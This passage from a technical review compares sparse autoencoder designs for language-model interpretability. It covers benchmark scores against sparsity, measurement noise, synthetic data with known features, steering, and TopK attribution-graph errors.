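| Automated interpretability | Often gets worse |
| Sparse probing | Tends to be best at moderate L0 |
| Feature absorption | Less absorption |
| RAVEL | Improves, even above 400 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Improves, most clearly above 400 |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Tends to be best at moderate L0 |
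| Unlearning | No trend reported |

Karvonen and colleagues had not expected RAVEL and TPP scores to be best at such a high L0. They suggest that a low L0 forces several concepts into one active latent, which fits the argument about feature mixing. But SCR tests something similar to TPP, and its scores are not best at such a high L0.

At L0 values below 100, BatchTopK had the highest fidelity, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealed and ReLU autoencoders. Between 100 and 500, most of the gaps nearly closed. The order was different on the other measures. Matryoshka did best on five of them (absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP) at L0 values from 40 to 200. P-annealed autoencoders had less absorption than Gated ones, despite their lower fidelity. ReLU autoencoders had the worst reconstruction, but the widest ones had the best single-latent probing scores of any design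 at L0 values above 200.

Loss recovered and automated interpretability also rose with dictionary width, but absorption got worse, and SCR scores fell for most designs. Matryoshka autoencoders had only slightly more absorption at larger widths, and their SCR scores generally improved.

### How large a difference has to be

Some of these rankings rest on noisy scores. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make this point in *SynthSAEBench*, but their only evidence is a plot of published SAEBench scores, and some of the scatter could reflect real differences between autoencoders. Chanin later measured the noise directly by scoring the same *Gemma Scope* autoencoder five times with different random seeds. The last column below shows how far apart two single scores must be for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level.

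| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, overall score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The original SAEBench used the five-dataset version of sparse probing, and scores on it fell within a narrow range. Many of the differences between designs on that measure are therefore probably too small to trust.

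Training also adds noise. In Chanin's comparison of four similar Matryoshka autoencoders, only seven of 34 scores separated the variants better than chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. This helps explain why researchers keep returning to reconstruction fidelity, which they can measure much more precisely than other properties.

A precise score can also measure the wrong thing. When Chanin removed 500 latents at a time, SCR and TPP scores fell as training went on, as if an untrained autoencoder were better than a trained one. On artificial data, an autoencoder built from the true features scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones on SCR with 10 latents.

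This weakens the case for Matryoshka, because two of its five wins are on SCR and TPP. Its lead on SCR is too large to be noise, since Karvonen and colleagues report margins of 30% to 40% for hierarchical designs on SCR and absorption, but it is weak evidence because SCR is a doubtful measure. The low absorption is more convincing, and so is the RAVEL result, because the overall RAVEL score hardly varies between runs. The best independent support comes from data with known features.

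### Where the true features are known

About two-thirds of the 16,384 artificial features in *SynthSAEBench* form 128 trees. A feature in a tree can be present only if its parent is, and two children of the same parent can't be present together, just as an animal can't be both a dog and a bird. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared five designs on this data, each with 4,096 latents and five seeds per setting.

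Besides F1, they report the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), the average absolute cosine similarity between the directions of latents and features paired one to one.

| Design | Explained variance | Match with true features |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pursuit | Highest | Poor |
| BatchTopK and JumpReLU | Intermediate | Intermediate |
| Matryoshka | Poor | Best, with a peak F1 of about 0.88 |
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | Poor | Poor |

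BatchTopK and JumpReLU had almost the same F1 at L0 values of 20 and 25. Matryoshka's lead shrank at the lowest L0 values, apparently because many of its latents died. An L0 of 25 suited most designs, which is below the true value of 34, as expected for autoencoders with latents for only a quarter of the features.

Raising L0 increases recall but reduces precision, so no L0 gave high values of both. Chanin's audit found that F1 falls once L0 passes its best value, while MCC stays high. An autoencoder can therefore have good directions and still activate them on the wrong inputs.

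### Matching pursuit

Matching pursuit had the best reconstruction in this benchmark but some of the worst latents. It has no separate encoder and chooses latents one at a time. It picks the latent whose direction best matches the input, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the process on the remainder until it has picked $k$ latents.

This can correct a weakness of ordinary encoders. In the earlier example with three directions 120 degrees apart, the ordinary encoder missed the weaker feature in $2d_1 + d_2$ and left a squared error of 0.75. Matching pursuit also begins by giving the first latent a value of 1.5. Subtracting that latent's contribution leaves $(0,\ 0.87)$, which matches $d_2$ best, so the second latent gets a value of 0.75. The squared error falls to 0.19, and both features now have an active latent.

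The same flexibility is harmful when the remainder comes from features without a latent, which make up three-quarters of the features here. Among 4,096 random directions, the closest one to such a feature typically captures about 2% of its squared length in 768 dimensions and about 6% in 256. Matching pursuit can therefore reduce the remainder slightly by activating latents whose own features are absent, whereas an ordinary encoder would usually leave those latents below the cutoff.

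Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's measurements fit this account. They varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, features overlapped more, and explained variance fell for the other designs but rose for matching pursuit, even as its F1 and MCC got worse.

*Tree SAE* (2026) reports a similar pattern using automated interpretability. Matching pursuit reconstructed best, but its latents were the least interpretable, and their interpretability scores fell as L0 rose. However, an autoencoder with its latents arranged in a tree reconstructed better than TopK and Matryoshka, and its latents were as interpretable as Matryoshka's, so reconstruction can improve without making latents less interpretable.

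### Changing L0 and changing the design

A much smaller experiment separates the effect of raising L0 from the effect of a better design. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a toy network to store 32 features, each present on 5% of inputs, in 8 dimensions. The network kept only 22 of them. Bal then trained TopK autoencoders with 128 latents on the network's activations and counted a feature as recovered if some decoder direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it.

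| k | Squared error | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| 13 | 0.0003 | 11% |

Reconstruction can improve while feature recovery gets worse. Raising $k$ from 4 to 13 cut the reconstruction error by 97% but lost nearly all the features. These values of $k$ are extreme, since an average input contains fewer than two features and 13 exceeds the number of dimensions.

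At a similar L0, however, the design with the lower error also recovered more features. TopK at $k = 4$ did better on both measures than an L1-trained autoencoder with an L0 of 4.4, which had an error of 0.0143 and recovered 77% of the features. This agrees with SAEBench, where every newer design beat ReLU on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP as well as on fidelity.

Bal also found latents that match a feature's direction but never fire for it. This happened for 2 of the 22 features in a well-trained autoencoder and for 17 in a poorly trained one. One cause is that the toy network stores some pairs of features in opposite directions. A single latent then matches both by absolute cosine similarity, but its value can't be negative, so it fires for only one of them. MCC also ignores the sign, so F1 is worth reporting alongside it.

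### Why explanations favour a low L0 and probes a higher one

In SAEBench, automated interpretability tends to be better at low L0. In *Sparse but Wrong*, sparse probing performs best near an L0 of 200. These results can both be right because automated interpretability tests how well we can explain when a given latent fires, while sparse probing tests whether any latent detects a given concept.

Suppose a latent has a value of 6 on each of 20 passages about baseball, 3 on each of 20 that mention baseball in passing, 1 on each of 20 about other sports, and 0 on each of 40 unrelated passages. Raising L0 lowers the cutoff for counting the latent as active. The table shows how well a short description predicts the latent's activity, and how well a probe can detect any mention of baseball from the latent's value.

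| Cutoff | Latent fires on | Description | Accuracy of description | Accuracy of probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 passages | "about baseball" | 100% | 80% |
| 2 | 40 passages | "mentions baseball" | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 60 passages | "mentions baseball" | 80% | 100% |

At the highest cutoff, the latent is easy to describe but misses the passing mentions. At the lowest, its weak activations make the description less accurate, because the language model that writes it is given mostly passages with strong activations. The probe isn't affected because it can learn to ignore values below 2. Chanin says this is why sparse probing doesn't penalise latents for firing too often.

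The example explains why probing improves as L0 rises from a low value, but not why it gets worse as L0 rises further. One possible reason is that too high an L0 damages the directions. Another is that SAEBench's version of the test averages each latent over all the tokens in a passage, so many weak false activations can add up.

The way SAEBench samples passages also makes the explanation test harder at high L0. The judge sees 14 passages for each latent, 10 of them random. If all 65,536 latents fired equally often, a random passage of 128 tokens would activate a given latent about 4% of the time at an L0 of 20 and about 71% of the time at an L0 of 640. At high L0, the judge therefore has many more weak activations to predict. At low L0, a judge that always answered "no" would score about 0.71, so a high score there is weaker evidence than it seems. Scores don't always fall as L0 rises,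 however. HierarchicalTopK, for example, scored about the same at 32 and 128 active latents.

A readable latent may also reveal little about the network. Karvonen and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia-1B and on a copy of it with random weights. The autoencoders trained on the original model scored only slightly higher on automated interpretability, but much higher on sparse probing. Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and instead froze parts of the autoencoder at random values. The frozen autoencoders scored comparably to fully trained ones on interpretability, and some also matched them on reconstruction. Good interpretability and reconstruction scores therefore don't establish that training has found the network's features. Sparse probing better distinguishes a trained language model from a random one, but Chanin, citing the full study by Korznikov and colleagues,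 notes that the frozen autoencoders match trained ones on this measure too.

### Words with two meanings

Another test measures whether latents distinguish the meanings of an ambiguous word. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in both sentences in half of the pairs and different meanings in the rest, as when "space" means outer space in one sentence and a gap between teeth in the other. Ideally, the word's most active latent is the same in both sentences only when the word has the same meaning in both.

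On GPT-2 small, ReLU had the highest F1, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK, the reverse of their usual order on fidelity. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that improving the trade-off between error and L0 doesn't necessarily produce latents with a single meaning.

The conclusion agrees with other evidence, but this experiment gives it little support. The TopK autoencoders used $k$ values of 96, 192 and 384 on activation vectors with 768 entries, and even the smallest is larger than most researchers would choose. Minegishi and colleagues describe half the number of dimensions as typical for $k$. They may have confused $k$ with the number of dead latents in the AuxK loss, which Gao and colleagues recommend setting to about half the number of dimensions. Minegishi and colleagues also trained on the evaluation dataset by default.

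F1 is also a poor summary of this test. If the most active latent depends only on the word, it is the same in every pair, so recall is 1, precision is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. An autoencoder that gives the right answer on 60% of both kinds of pair distinguishes meanings to some extent, but its F1 is only 0.60. Accuracy would rank the two correctly, at 50% and 60%.

Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge a further problem with looking only at the most active latent. That latent may represent something other than the word's meaning, such as the word's position in the text, while a weaker latent separates the meanings well.

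### Detecting concepts with and without an autoencoder

For practical use, the relevant comparison is with methods that don't need an autoencoder, such as training a classifier directly on the activation vectors of labelled examples. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared such classifiers with probes trained on latents. According to Chanin, the latents did worse than plain logistic regression when data were scarce, when labels contained errors, and when the test data differed from the training data. Chanin adds that a Google DeepMind team reached a similar result on a safety-related task in 2025. In the title of its report, the team said it was giving sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

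*SynthSAEBench* reproduces the gap even though its features are linear directions by construction. Supervised classifiers detect these features better than the best autoencoder does, so the activation vectors contain information that the autoencoders fail to extract. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that better designs or training could close the gap. Their result doesn't rule out that nonlinear features also contribute to the gap in language models.

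Unlike a classifier, which needs labels for a known concept, an autoencoder can suggest concepts that nobody has labelled. These comparisons don't test that use, but they do count against using an autoencoder to detect a concept when labels are available.

### Steering

Steering means changing a network's internal activations to change what it writes. *AxBench* (2025) compared ways of making a language model include a given concept in its answers and reported that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders. Prompting, which means asking the model to include the concept, worked much better than any other method.

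In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that the autoencoders were better than their labels. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag posts by topic, and looked for latents in Gemma-2-9B autoencoders that fire often on posts with a particular tag. For each forum, they kept up to 50 of the best matches and chose a separate steering strength for each latent. The latents steered about as well on several forums as LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small number of added weights, but prompting was still better.

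The study tested only latents that closely matched a common tag, which explains part of the improvement. The tags are also simpler than AxBench's concepts, and prompting improved with them too. The LoRA score comes from AxBench's own concepts, so it isn't fully comparable. But easier labels alone would not explain why latents almost matched prompting on how well the answers included the concept. A more cautious reading is that some latents steer well and can be found using labelled data.

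Sparsity made little difference to these results. Jørgensen and Hansen found similar performance with low and high L0, contrary to an earlier study that linked interpretability to steering most clearly at low L0. Fidelity should matter little as well, because of how this method works. It sets the value of latent $f$ to $\alpha$, decodes, and adds back the original reconstruction error $x - \hat{x}$. The vector that enters the next layer is then

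$$\hat{x} + (\alpha - z_f)\,d_f + (x - \hat{x}) = x + (\alpha - z_f)\,d_f$$

When steering with a single feature, the reconstruction cancels out, leaving the original activation vector plus a multiple of one decoder direction. A more accurate autoencoder therefore improves steering only if its training has also produced better directions.

### Latents near the cutoff

Researchers also use latents to build attribution graphs, which estimate how much each latent in one layer changes each latent in a later one, using derivatives taken before any intervention. In a TopK autoencoder, these estimates can be far off near the cutoff. Suppose $k = 2$ and the three largest encoder values are 5, 3.1 and 3.0. If an intervention lowers the second value by 0.2, its latent drops from 3.1 to 0 and the third latent jumps from 0 to 3.0. The graph predicts a drop of only 0.2 in the second latent and no change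 in the third.

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) found that such jumps are common in five pairs of public TopK autoencoders for small Pythia models. In 74% to 89% of cases, setting a single latent to zero changed which latents the next layer's autoencoder selected. In those cases, the latents that entered or left the selection accounted for an average of 73% to 84% of the squared change in latent values.

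Li's remedy is to add the predicted changes to all the encoder values and then apply the TopK rule again. On one pair of layers in Pythia-70M, this reduced the median error in the predicted change from 74% of the true change to 12%.

Better predictions of the latents did not lead to better predictions of the model's behaviour. Li tested this on grammar, measuring how an intervention changes the model's preference for the verb form that agrees with the subject. The average error was 0.146 for the ordinary graph, 0.285 for the corrected one, and 0.237 for predicting no change. When one latent replaces another, the reconstruction changes more than the activation vector does, and an opposite change in the reconstruction error cancels the excess. Li's test kept the reconstruction error fixed, so it left out that opposite change. A correct conclusion about which latents an intervention switches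 on can therefore still be misleading about the network.

ReLU autoencoders are much less prone to this problem, because a latent that switches on starts from zero instead of jumping to the cutoff. On the same two layers of one model, the ordinary graph's median error was 7.5% for a ReLU pair and 79% for a TopK pair. The ReLU autoencoders reconstructed less accurately, leaving 17% and 22% of the variance unexplained at the two layers, compared with 13% and 16% for TopK. The pairs differ in training, and Li did not match their L0. Even so, the TopK pair was much harder to analyse with a standard tool, despite its better reconstruction. JumpReLU and BatchTopK latents also jump at a threshold, but Li did not measure them.

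The cutoff also affects how closely the graphs from two autoencoders agree. Li trained several autoencoders on the same layers with different random seeds, then tried to rebuild one autoencoder's graph from another's by writing each direction as a combination of the other's directions. This recovered 85% of the graph using all the other autoencoder's latents, but only 47% using just its selected latents. Adding back the tenth of the unselected latents closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the difference, while adding back a random tenth recovered 11%. Much of the apparent disagreement between two graphs therefore comes from latents that one autoencoder selected and the other narrowly left out.
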